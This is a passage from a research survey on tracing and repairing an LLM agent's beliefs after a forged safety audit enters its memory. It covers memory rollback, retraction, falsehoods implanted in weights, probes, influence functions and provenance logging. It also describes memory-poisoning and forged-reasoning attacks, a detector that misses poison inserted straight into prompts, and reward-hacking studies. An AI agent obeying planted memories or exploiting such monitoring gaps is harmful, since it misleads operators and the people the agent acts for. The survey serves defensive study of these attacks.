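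Six ordinary memory systems left between 70% and 94% of the affected memories available to the agent. MemoRepair left none, because the experiment supplied complete links and the system withdraws everything they reach. After a deletion, MemoRepair restored 22.4% of the derived memories that had a possible repair in one benchmark and 5.1% in another. Attempting every possible repair would have raised these figures only to 24.6% and 5.5%. After a correction, which supplies new material to build from, it restored 45.1% and 33.1% in the same benchmarks. If an operator deletes a forged audit and has nothing to replace it with, much of what the agent derived from it will therefore probably stay withdrawn.

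Restoring an earlier copy of the whole memory would avoid the need for links. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this after faults such as a half-finished write, and it recovered the complete saved state in tests. Restoring a copy loses more information when the belief has been in use for weeks. The agent acquired b1 on 2 March, and going back to the day before would also remove Southgate's delivery time, the registry entry and the latest prices. MemTxn also checks each new memory against its source before accepting it. In a test, it accepted all 60 supported statements and rejected all 179 altered ones. But the check doesn't establish that the source is true, so it wouldn't have caught the claim that Northfield had passed, which did appear on the web page.

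### Rollback repair, step by step

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, by Wang and colleagues, goes beyond the memory store and repairs the agent's run as well. Their method starts from a failed run and a list of memories that somebody has already diagnosed as faulty:

1. *Trace.* It finds the step that wrote the faulty memory, or starts from the memory itself if the run contains no such step, and follows the links forward.
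2. *Check support.* It keeps an affected claim, plan, answer or memory change if at least one of the sources it cites is neither faulty nor affected. The user's request doesn't count as a source here. A tool call stands or falls with the plan behind it.
3. *Plan.* It deletes the faulty memories and marks the unsupported steps as invalid. From these it selects the steps that could have influenced the final answer, along with any other invalid steps needed to rerun them.
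4. *Replay.* It reruns the selected steps in their original order with the repaired memory, then writes a new final answer.

Deleting the bad memory is often not enough without the replay. In one shopping case, a planted price made store C look more expensive than store B. The agent had already compared the prices and recommended store B, and it gave the right answer only after the repair called the price-comparison tool again. All six alternative methods failed in this case.

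The method accepts a single unaffected source in step 2 because the run's record lists what each step cited, not which combinations of sources would have been enough to support it. If the method required every cited source to be unaffected, it would discard the approval note because of b1. It would need the purchasing rules or another model's judgment to test whether the remaining sources justify the whole decision. Wang and colleagues chose a test that needs only the links, and they call it deliberately lenient.

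This test can keep a decision that should be removed. Suppose the agent had given two reasons for skipping the inspection: Northfield had passed its audit, and the deadline was only six weeks away. The second reason is true and does not depend on b1, so the method would keep D3, even though a tight deadline is no evidence that the goods are safe.

The test is looser still for derived memories, which also count as supported if their links lead back to a user's request. Since an agent does most things because a user asked, nearly every derived memory can pass. In the main experiment, 141 of 143 passed, and the method quarantined none. Even an unsupported derived memory stays active unless it repeats a specific detail from the faulty memory, such as a number, date or status. "Northfield's deliveries need no inspection" repeats no such detail from b1, so the method would probably leave it active.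 The experiment therefore provides very little evidence of how well the method cleans up derived memories.

### When the failure comes back

Wang and colleagues tested rollback repair on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. A case counted as recovered if the new answer contained every required fact and none of the faulty ones. With GPT-4o, rollback repair recovered 85.3% of cases. The best alternative, in which a model reads the failed run and judges what to fix, recovered 77.3%. Rollback repair also used 41.8% fewer model calls, 5.7 per case against 9.8.

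They then loaded each repaired memory into a fresh agent and repeated the last request. The failure came back in 26.6% of the cases recovered by rollback repair and 12.1% of those recovered by the model's repair. The approximate share of all cases that stayed fixed is the share recovered multiplied by the share of those that did not fail again.

| Model | Repair method | Recovered | Failed again, of those recovered | Fixed and stayed fixed |
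|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Rollback repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | About 63% |
| GPT-4o | Model judges what to fix | 77.3% | 12.1% | About 68% |
| GPT-4o | Rollback repair, rerunning nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | About 78% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | Rollback repair | 73.3% | 9.1% | About 67% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | Model judges what to fix | 74.0% | 10.8% | About 66% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Rollback repair | 66.0% | 6.1% | About 62% |
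| Qwen3.6-27B | Model judges what to fix | 61.3% | 19.6% | About 49% |

On GPT-4o, rollback repair's lead disappeared by this measure. Rerunning nearly every step did best, but took 24 model calls per case. With the other two models, rollback repair was no worse than the model's judgment, so the high recurrence may be partly specific to GPT-4o.

Most of the recurrence came from stale beliefs. With GPT-4o, rollback repair recovered 94.1% of the stale cases, but 78.1% of those recovered cases failed again, while none of the recovered poisoning cases did. This is probably because deleting an outdated record doesn't supply the current one, and a rerun counted as a failure if the correct fact was missing. For example, if an operator deletes Southgate's nine-week delivery time without recording the new four-week figure, the agent may answer correctly today from the supplier's email but have no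 delivery time to use next month.

The support check didn't improve recovery. Without it, the method recovered 88.0% of cases, and recurrence was almost the same (26.5%). The difference in recovery is four cases out of 150 in a single run, so it may be chance. But removing the check raised the number of model calls by 14% and lowered the share of sound memories preserved from 100% to 98.6%.

A second test had 50 cases, 45 of which contained two to four planted memories. Rollback repair recovered 68% of the cases, compared with 54% for the next best method and 26% for the model's judgment. In one case, three planted memories gave the same wrong name for a button. The judging model deleted all three but still repeated the wrong name in its answer.

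### Repairing the memory or reading the sources again

An agent could avoid much of this by keeping fewer derived beliefs and rereading its sources before each decision. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared the two approaches on hospital records, using two small models. The agent had to list a patient's medications after the hospital revoked or replaced a document. Chu counted every token used to build, repair and consult the memory.

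Repairing only the affected memories used a tenth to a fifth of the tokens needed to rebuild everything. But on short records not used in development, the whole process used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as rereading the documents. When Chu lengthened the records to about 10,000 tokens with irrelevant material, it took 2 to 14 uses before memory required fewer total tokens than rereading everything. Part of that saving arose because the models' notes on the longer documents were cut off. Rereading only the relevant sources used the fewest tokens at every length.

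In 288 attempts, no agent listed a revoked drug, which is unsurprising because every method had removed the revoked document or the notes derived from it. Replacements were harder for agents with repaired or rebuilt memories. When a prescription's strength changed, they reported the new strength for 8 or 9 of 13 patients, while agents that reread the documents reported it for all 13. In every failure, the new strength was in the prompt but the model left it out. A follow-up on other patients found differences in the same direction, but none of its four main tests reached statistical significance.

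In MemShift, Xu and colleagues measured detecting a change and correcting for it separately, and found the same gap. Four open-weight models could recalculate at most 25% of the changed values that depended on a rule applied to many records, even when the memory had detected the change. Two Claude models got more than 90% right when they had all the relevant records. The purchasing agent's b2, "Northfield quotes the lowest price", is a value of this kind, so an ordinary program should find the minimum when a new quote arrives.

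Rereading the registry entry and a few quotes before each order would probably be less work for the purchasing agent than maintaining a large store of derived beliefs. It would help the agent make its next decision correctly, but the operator would still need the links to find out that the agent had waived an inspection in March.

### The delivery nobody inspected

Suppose the operator discovers the forgery on 15 April. Northfield's first delivery arrived on 10 April, the warehouse accepted it without inspection, and half the parts are already in use.

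Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. On 20 March, the waiver could have met all three, since the agent could have put the inspection back on the calendar. By 15 April it no longer could, because the warehouse and Northfield had both acted on it.

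The remaining option is compensation, a new action that offsets the old one. *POLAR* (2026) traces its use in agents to the saga, a database pattern from 1987. Each step of a long process has a compensating step, and if the process fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that compensation can itself fail. Here the operator can have the unused parts inspected and find out where the others went, but nobody can inspect the installed parts as they were on arrival. Northfield might also refuse to take back goods that the buyer has already accepted.

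Even a reversible change can be dangerous to undo if other people have changed the same file or record since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let somebody else edit it afterwards, and then restored the saved original, which wiped out the later edit. Merging instead kept later edits to separate paragraphs and left overlapping ones for a person to resolve. The operator should therefore add the missing inspection to the current calendar, because restoring the calendar from March would delete everything colleagues have booked since.

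Deciding in advance which actions can be undone is also difficult. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 agent tools, and one of them then reviewed a sample with AI assistance. Of the 148 ratings from the review, only 75 matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. Some of the differences were about whether to count what outsiders might have noticed, and about who could carry out the recovery.

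| Decision | While b1 is only suspected and the agent hasn't acted | On 15 April, with b1 known to be forged |
|---|---|---|
| D1: order from Northfield | Allow it if b2 and b5 are vetted and enough on their own | Keep the order, but decide again if Northfield turns out to have failed an audit |
| D2: turn down Southgate | Allow it | Leave it alone |
| D3: skip the inspection | Refuse it until the auditor confirms the report | Inspect the unused parts and trace the installed ones |

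The waiver note is the most urgent item on 15 April, because the second delivery may already be on its way. The operator should withdraw the note and book an inspector for that delivery before dealing with the parts from the first delivery.

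## Beliefs that leave no record

The operator can find and withdraw the waiver note because it is a record in the agent's memory. Other beliefs are harder to remove. The agent may have read b1 earlier in an ongoing conversation, or the model may have learned it in training.

A dependency graph needs something to link to, such as a record with an identifier and a version. Training creates no such record. It adjusts billions of numbers, none of which is an entry for Northfield's audit. Text in a conversation does have a record, the message that contained it, but an operator can mark that message as withdrawn without changing anything inside the model.

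### Text the model has already read

A language model stores two lists of numbers for each token at every layer, a key and a value, which later tokens use to fetch information through attention. The model computes these numbers partly from earlier tokens, so those stored for "skip the inspection" may carry information from b1. A message that withdraws b1 only adds text at the end, and the model has to work out what to disregard.

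Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested how well models do this. In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate with priority or, if none has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, so the model chooses B. The next message withdraws the statement about priority and repeats the question. In half the cases B also has the highest score and is still the right choice, and in the other half another candidate is the right choice. Park and colleagues ran this task and three existing reasoning tests on ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

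| Task | Correct before the withdrawal | Correct after, when the answer should stay | Correct after, when it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| Tracking a changing situation (bAbI) | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |

On three of the four tasks, the models' more common error was giving up an answer that still had support. An agent told that the audit has been withdrawn might make the same mistake with D1 and cancel the order. Some models apparently treated candidate B as disqualified and compared only the other two. De Kleer warned against this confusion between having no grounds for a statement and believing it false.

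Letting the models write a short reason before answering raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. In cases where the answer should stay the same, telling them to review the remaining evidence added only 3.2 percentage points on average across the four tasks. Training on a task added 32 to 53 points on that task in those cases, but training on the candidate task added only 2 to 6 points on the others.

Park and colleagues also tested which part of the conversation the models were drawing on by stopping the prompt's last token from attending to the original evidence or to the model's first answer. On the candidate task, when the answer should stay the same, blocking the evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 points and blocking the first answer raised it by 0.9 points. The other tasks showed no consistent pattern. Tokens generated afterwards could still attend to everything, so the experiment can't show where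 a withdrawn belief survives.

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that a retracted belief can still have an effect. One of its tasks resembles the circuit problems that EL and de Kleer's programs worked on. The model starts with a list of possible faults, such as a dead battery, and after each instrument reading it has to name those still possible. A later message corrects an earlier reading, which may make some excluded faults possible again. Similarly, an agent that dropped the inspection because of b1 has to reconsider the inspection once b1 is retracted.

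Qwen3.5-9B gave the wrong list after a correction in 62.7% of the circuit cases. It also failed 60.0% of cases in a second task, which asked it to name the rules that could explain a series of yes-or-no results. A case counted as a failure if any of several repeated runs went wrong. The model also failed 43.2% and 47.0% of cases in which the new evidence was redundant and the list should have stayed the same, so the retracted evidence probably doesn't explain all the errors. But failures became more common as the gap between the wrong evidence and its correction grew.

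To see what was going wrong, Xu and colleagues asked the model to rank all the possibilities at each turn. Possibilities that a correction should have restored often stayed low in the ranking. Sometimes the model ranked a correct possibility first and still left it out of its list.

They then trained a copy of the model with rewards for correct lists, which cut failures after a correction to 15.9% on circuits and 8.0% on rules. Using only rules-task cases that the trained copy got right and the original got wrong, they measured the average difference between the two models' internal values. Adding this difference to the original model, a technique called steering, reduced its failures after a correction by 92.3% on rules and 23.5% on circuits. A fixed change to the model's internal state can therefore fix many of these errors, though it does not identify which retracted statement caused them.

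The operator should therefore not rely on a message saying "ignore the audit". It is safer to start a new conversation without b1 or anything the agent derived from it, so that the software recomputes all the keys and values from clean text. Reusing values stored after the agent read b1 could bring back b1's influence. The claim may also return from outside. In *When Generated Information Returns* (2026), models wrote a series of articles using earlier articles and a packet of outside accounts. Removing a false detail from the earlier articles did not keep it out of later ones, because the packet still supplied the competing accounts.

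### False facts learned in training

Starting a new conversation does not change beliefs stored in the model's weights. Researchers study such beliefs by training them into a model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false statements, one at a time. For each, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, in which the statement was true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and the same number of ordinary web pages. One of the statements was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

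The tests checked whether the models used the false facts in tasks that did not ask about them, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The models generally did, except with the most absurd facts. They mostly kept believing the facts when told that somebody had just trained them on something false, and when another model argued against the facts for four turns. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a separate test on Qwen3-32B.

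Models believed the absurd facts less consistently. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. A passed safety audit is plausible, so the model would probably hold b1 more firmly.

Methods for editing a fact by directly changing selected weights date from about 2022. Slocum and colleagues tried a 2025 version, AlphaEdit, and found that it often changed one consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief. An operator who corrected b1 this way might change the agent's answer about the audit but not its decision about the inspection.

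A model can state a belief that its decisions don't reflect, or make decisions that reflect a belief it doesn't state. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and compared them with models trained the same way on the true capitals. Each model then answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities. A fixed program used the answers to choose one of eight city cards, so only the model's answers could change the choice.

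After training on 1,000 false statements about each country, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time on direct questions. But the program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. Some of this gap comes from the design, because the program can correct one wrong answer out of the seven.

When trained on half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice moved from the true capital to the false one. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way in only 3 games on average. So D3 may have rested on the false belief even if the agent correctly says that Northfield never passed an audit, and a false answer doesn't show that the belief led to D3.

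Searching the agent's output for the original claim can also miss it. In a second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. The models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, but only seven of those gave the figure 183.

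Retraining on the truth may not repair the decisions. In one version of the capitals experiment, corrected models preferred the true capital on at least 96.4% of direct questions, but their choices in the game were right only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Models that had received the same correction without the false training scored 88.4%. The corrected models' yes-or-no answers had become almost random. The models were not simply still acting on the false belief, since the program chose the false capital in only 25 of 825 games. The damage was much smaller when the original training had included the true statements alongside the false ones. Both results come from a few runs of one model. Still, anyone who retrains a model to remove b1 should rerun decisions like D3 as well as asking the model about the audit.

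A model can also pass many tests of belief while the belief fails to have an effect that one would expect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The model expressed that belief in every kind of test they tried, including debate. They hoped the belief would prevent a known side effect, in which models that learn to cheat on coding tasks also start to misbehave elsewhere. But after learning to cheat, the models trained on the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen them. Giving a similar message in the prompt during the coding training did prevent the side effect.

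### Whether the model used what a probe can read

An investigator with access to the model can look for b1 in its internal values. The usual tool is a linear probe, which calculates

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the list of internal values at one layer and one token, and *w* and *b* are numbers learned from labelled examples. To build a truth probe, researchers train it on statements that they know to be true or false. They can then apply it to "Northfield passed its safety audit".

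Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary truth probes classified most of their implanted facts as true and the real facts these replaced as false. They also trained a stricter probe on a smaller model to detect implanted falsehoods, and it caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones, including every false fact about events after the model's original training data ended. A clean result from a probe would therefore be weak evidence that nobody had planted b1.

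If the probe does find b1, the model may still not have used it for D3. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured this gap in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It split a truth probe into features of the model's internal values, then compared the features that mattered most to the probe with those that most affected the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Switching off features that appeared in both changed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

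A test of use has to change the internal values and see whether the decision changes. One method, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work, removes the direction that the probe found and measures the effect on the model's behaviour. Another is activation patching, which for D3 would work like this:

1. Run the decision about Northfield and save the model's internal values.
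2. Run the same decision about an invented supplier that the model knows nothing about.
3. Run the Northfield decision again, but at one layer replace the values at the supplier's name with those from the second run.
4. Check whether the agent now keeps the inspection, and repeat the test at other layers and positions.

If the model no longer waives the inspection, the values at that point helped produce the waiver. But those values may contain other things the model has learned about Northfield, so the investigator would also need to remove only the direction that represents the audit and compare the effect with that of removing a random direction.

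Probing and patching can disagree in either direction. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found places in the last layer where a probe could read the count but patching had no effect. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, show how the two kinds of test can work together. They collected wrong answers that three small models contradicted when questioned separately. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but answer correctly when asked where she was born. The models took back at most about a quarter of these answers. A truth probe trained on unrelated questions predicted which ones they would take back. When Yang and Jia pushed the models' internal values towards "incorrect"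 at the end of the answer, the models retracted more than 70% of the time. Pushing towards "correct" reduced retractions almost to zero.

The experiment shows that the belief the probe measured affected what the models did, and that a model's belief while answering can differ from what it says when asked later. For D3, the investigator should therefore take the readings from a replay of the decision itself, not from a separate question about Northfield.

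### Tracing an output to its training data

Influence functions estimate which training documents made an output more likely. In the simplest test, somebody would remove one document, train the model again and see what changed. That would take a full training run for every document. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model:

influence(*z*, *z*′) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

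Here *z* is a training document and *z*′ is the output being investigated, such as "skip the inspection". The loss *L* measures how badly the model predicts a text, and its gradient ∇*L* shows how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. The matrix *H* describes how the average training loss curves around the current weights, and its inverse converts the document's gradient into an estimate of how far the weights would move if the document were removed from training. A high score means the output would be less likely if the model had been trained without the document.

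The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. *H* is also far too large to invert for a language model, so researchers have to approximate it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on larger networks.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three approximations on small models whose training they controlled. They trained each model with and without the sentences that connected pairs of names, such as Paris and France, and kept the facts that only the fully trained model had learned. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each fact contained both names. At best, 35% did in one collection of texts and 26% did in Wikipedia. In a closer look at Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top sentences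 mentioned only one of the two names. For D3, an investigator might get a list of documents that mention Northfield but not its audit.

Facts also often have more than one source in the training data. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts covered in its training text, and it lost only 261 of them when trained without the connecting sentences. Other text may have supported the rest, or the model may have guessed them from the options in the test. Facts with more than one source are another case of overdetermination, which a score for removing one document at a time can miss, just as a replay that removes one copy of b1 can.

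Larger models have not given much better results. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another 2025 study, an ordinary keyword search was better at finding documents that stated the fact.

The work also takes a lot of computation. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 hours of GPU time, including failed runs, although they scored only samples of about five million sentences. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check influence scores by retraining. Attribution methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. These methods require the model's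 weights and training data, so the purchasing agent's operator, who probably rents the model, couldn't run any of them.

### Linking D3 to a belief in the weights

Suppose the model learned b1 in training and the agent never read it. The prompt for D3 contains only b2 to b5, and the agent still skips the inspection. The operator can't remove b1 from the prompt for a replay, but can replace "Northfield" throughout with a name the model has never seen. The operator leaves the price and the registry entry unchanged and runs the decision 20 times under each name. If the agent skips the inspection in 90% of runs for Northfield and 20% for the unknown supplier, something the model associates with the name influenced D3. That could be the audit or a general impression that Northfield is reliable.

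| Method | What it requires | What it could show about D3 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the agent's reasoning | Stored reasoning | A link to b1, if the agent mentioned the audit |
| Replay with the supplier renamed | The ability to rerun the agent | Whether anything learned about Northfield steered the decision |
| Replay with the truth about the audit in the prompt | The ability to rerun the agent | Whether knowing the truth would have changed the decision |
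| Truth probe | The model's internal values | Whether the model represented b1 as true when it decided |
| Patching or steering | The ability to change internal values | Whether that representation affected the decision |
| Influence functions | Weights and training data | Which documents may have taught the model b1 |
| Retraining without those documents | Training data and a lot of computing power | Whether the documents steered the decision |

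Most operators can use only the first three methods. Renaming and correcting the supplier's record take no more effort than a replay, so they are the best place to start. If both change D3 and the agent's reasoning mentions an audit that no record contains, the operator has good reason to link D3 to b1.

The dependency graph can help a little if it includes a node for each version of the model, linked to every decision that version made. If the developer later announces that somebody poisoned a version's training data, the operator at least knows which decisions may have been affected. When the agent states a reason that it didn't get from its memory or prompt, the tracker can record that reason as a belief with the model version as its source.

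The operator can block D3 without finding b1, by requiring every waived inspection to rest on a vetted audit record from outside the agent. If the model merely believes that Northfield passed, no such record exists and the gate refuses the waiver. The agent might write what it believes into its own memory and cite that note, so the gate also has to reject notes with no recorded outside source.

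## Judging whether a tracker can be trusted

Suppose a tracker reports that D3 rested on b1 and that D2 did not. An operator who acts on this report will reinstate the inspection and leave Southgate rejected. Reinstating the inspection is justified if the link between D3 and b1 is correct. Leaving Southgate rejected also requires evidence that the tracker would have recorded a link between D2 and b1 if there were one.

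### Does the log contain the agent's memory reads?

Some agents read their memory by calling a tool, and the call appears in the log. In others, the surrounding software searches the memory and adds the results to the prompt before the model runs, so a log of tool calls doesn't record the read.

Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, measured how much this matters. A planted memory told the agent to email an outsider, and a detector flagged any run in which the agent read its memory and later sent an email. When GPT-4.1 had to call a memory tool, the detector flagged all 39 successful attacks. When the software inserted the planted text into the prompt, the detector flagged none of the 57. An operator can fix this by logging memory retrieval as a separate event, which common logging standards already define. Storing every prompt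 in full would also preserve the inserted text.

Even when the log includes the read, it shows only that the read came before the action. In another of Leong's experiments, the harmful instruction reached the agent through the prompt. In 12 of 40 successful attacks, the agent also looked up harmless facts before sending the email, so an investigator relying on the log would have blamed those facts. Conversely, two models read the planted instruction in all 20 of their runs and never followed it.

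### How many of its alarms are false?

Reading memory and then sending a message is also how a careful agent does ordinary work, such as looking up a deadline before emailing the team. Leong's rule caught 98% of successful attacks and flagged only 7% of failed ones, but that test included no harmless tasks. Leong then gave 13 models harmless tasks in 4,160 sessions. The rule raised false alarms in 24.7% of sessions when reading memory was optional and 57.6% when it was required. The rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on whether they usually checked their memory before writing.

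When attacks are rare, false alarms at these rates far outnumber true ones. Suppose agents send 10,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks. At the lowest rate, the detector flags 24.7% of the 9,900 harmless messages, or about 2,445, compared with at most 100 true alarms. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that it catches 98 of the attacks.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
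|---|---|---|---|
| 57.6% | 5,702 | 98 | 1.7% |
| 24.7% | 2,445 | 98 | 3.9% |
| 5% | 495 | 98 | 16.5% |
| 1% | 99 | 98 | About 50% |

An operator should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate on ordinary work and an estimate of how common real cases are. Tracing from a known forgery is easier than watching all traffic, because the operator only has to consider decisions made with b1 in view. If one in ten of those decisions relied on b1, and a tracker had the same error rates as Leong's detector (98% caught, 24.7% false alarms), about 31% of the decisions it flagged would be real cases.

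Leong also tried flagging only messages to people outside the company. The combined rule still flagged 58 of 129 legitimate emails to clients, vendors and auditors. Leong had recommended the memory rule as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper, but withdrew that advice in the latest version. The recipient check would be least useful for an agent like the purchasing agent, which writes to outside suppliers all the time.

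A rate measured on one system may not hold on another. GPT-4.1 sent harmless emails without reading its memory first when it had to look up facts by their exact names, but when it could search by meaning, it searched before emailing in 33 of 40 runs.

### Does the trail survive a reset?

Long tasks fill the model's context, so some agents clear it and continue from a short set of notes. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, built an agent that records its plan and the facts it has verified, and can then discard the rest of the conversation. They altered entries by hand in runs that had otherwise succeeded to test whether the agent would detect errors in its notes.

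| What they altered | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| The plan, just after the agent wrote it | Followed the altered plan without objection |
| A fact, while the search results behind it were still in the conversation | Often noticed the inconsistency |
| A fact written before a reset | Never recovered |

The study is qualitative and gives no error rates, but the pattern clearly arose because the reset had removed the evidence that could have exposed the altered fact. If somebody changed b4 from six weeks to twelve after a reset, the purchasing agent would no longer have in view the project plan that contradicts the change. Zhu and colleagues suggest attaching a pointer to the evidence for each fact, so that the agent can fetch it again. The record for D1 has such a pointer in its source column, and an operator should check that it still works after a reset.

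Resets were also more common in failed runs (0.28 per run for the fully trained agent) than in successful ones (0.12), probably because difficult tasks fill the context faster. The trail is therefore most likely to be broken in the runs an investigator wants to examine.

### What do summaries do to the links?

Many agents have a model summarise the conversation when it gets too long. If a summary merges b1 and b5 into "Northfield is approved and certified", nobody can withdraw b1 alone unless the summary keeps links to both.

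Summaries also add material. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) studied 667 summaries written by OpenClaw's summariser during simulated office and household tasks on phone-style apps. A judge model looked for the source of each entry in the tool outputs and the previous summary. It found no source for 3.4% of exact identifiers, 21.0% of decisions, 67.7% of open to-do items and 86.1% of pending user requests. The judge was strict, so these figures are upper limits on the share of unsupported entries.

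An entry without a source may still be correct, since a to-do item is a plan and tool outputs don't usually contain plans. But the agent can no longer tell the summariser's plans from established facts. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific summary entry, and no tool output supported 22 of those entries. In one case, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summariser turned this into an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found. A tracker could link that action to the summary entry, but it would find no source for the entry itself.

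Min and Chen deleted unsupported entries each time the agent summarised, which raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%. Deleting them once would not be enough, because each summary contained about four unsupported decisions or to-do items, most of them new.

The agent's own account becomes less reliable too. In *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a coding agent treated the summariser's judgement as something it had established itself. Another agent cited the summary for a detail that wasn't in it. An operator should therefore check any link to a summary against the summary's text.

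Ordinary software bugs can also destroy links. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a program that merged an agent's lessons but copied only a fixed list of fields. The program silently dropped the rest, including the count of earlier lessons that supported each merged one. The developers added an automatic check that compares total support before and after merging. An operator can ask for the same check on source links.

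### Does everything lead to everything?

A tracker can also fail by keeping too many links. Investigators of computer break-ins build graphs of which programs read and wrote which files, then trace an alert back to its origin. They have long had this problem, which they call dependency explosion. *HADES* (2024) explains that tracers cautiously treat each input to a long-running program as a cause of everything the program does afterwards. *ProGQL* (2025) attributes the problem to using "happened before" as evidence of dependence.

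An agent in a long session is a program of this kind. Suppose it handles 200 purchases, reads five new beliefs for each, and makes one decision per purchase. Linking every decision to everything the agent has read so far gives

5 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 100,500 links

If each decision used only the five beliefs about its own purchase, at most 1,000 of these links are true. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a security system that deliberately works this way. After the agent receives sensitive data, the system marks the agent and every command it later starts as tainted for the rest of the session, and restricts where they can send data. This is reasonable for preventing leaks, but the mark doesn't show which command used the data.

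Forensic graphs can be too large for anyone to review. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) reports that they can exceed a million links, while technical managers in one survey wanted about 10 to 100. In *The Case for LLM-Enhanced Backward Tracking*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested ways of shrinking such graphs on three attacks hidden in logs of 829,000 to 1.8 million events. Two older methods kept 76 to 252 events, of which 9% to 23% belonged to the attack. A new method, in which a language model judges each event in context, kept 51 to 73 events, of which 43% to 53% belonged to the attack. It still missed 15% to 23% of the attack, so a graph short enough to read can be incomplete.

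Forensic tools also reduce the problem by dividing a program's run into units of work. The purchasing agent's tracker could treat each purchase as a unit and connect purchases only through notes the agent saved and later retrieved. This is safe only if the agent also starts a new conversation for each purchase. Otherwise, text from an earlier purchase is still in the context and can influence a later one without passing through a note.

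An operator can quickly check for dependency explosion by tracing forward from an unimportant belief, such as Northfield's phone number. If the trace reaches most of the agent's decisions, a trace from b1 will be little help in identifying the decisions that rested on b1.

### Could the record itself be false?

So far the errors have been accidental, but an attacker may also try to mislead the tracker. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) shows that attackers can forge an agent's remembered reasoning, which the agent then trusts as its own, and that source labels alone don't expose the forgery. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao et al., 2026) shows that even true experiences can produce a misleading memory, depending on which ones go into it and in what order.

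An investigation can also attribute a failure to the wrong part of the system. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) applied an existing attribution method to 64 failures that a memory entry had caused, and it attributed all 64 to the model. An operator who accepted that result might retrain the model and leave the bad entry in place. A counterfactual test of the memory entries found the responsible one 87.5% of the time with no false alarms. An operator should therefore replay the failure without the suspect memories before accepting that the model is at fault.

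*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) checks claims about past actions against a separate ledger of what the agent did, ignoring the memory's wording. For a note that somebody inspected a delivery, the ledger should contain the matching booking. In tests with three models, this stopped every attack that relied on forged reasoning. It would not expose b1, which is a claim about Northfield's past rather than the agent's actions.

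### What does a signed log protect?

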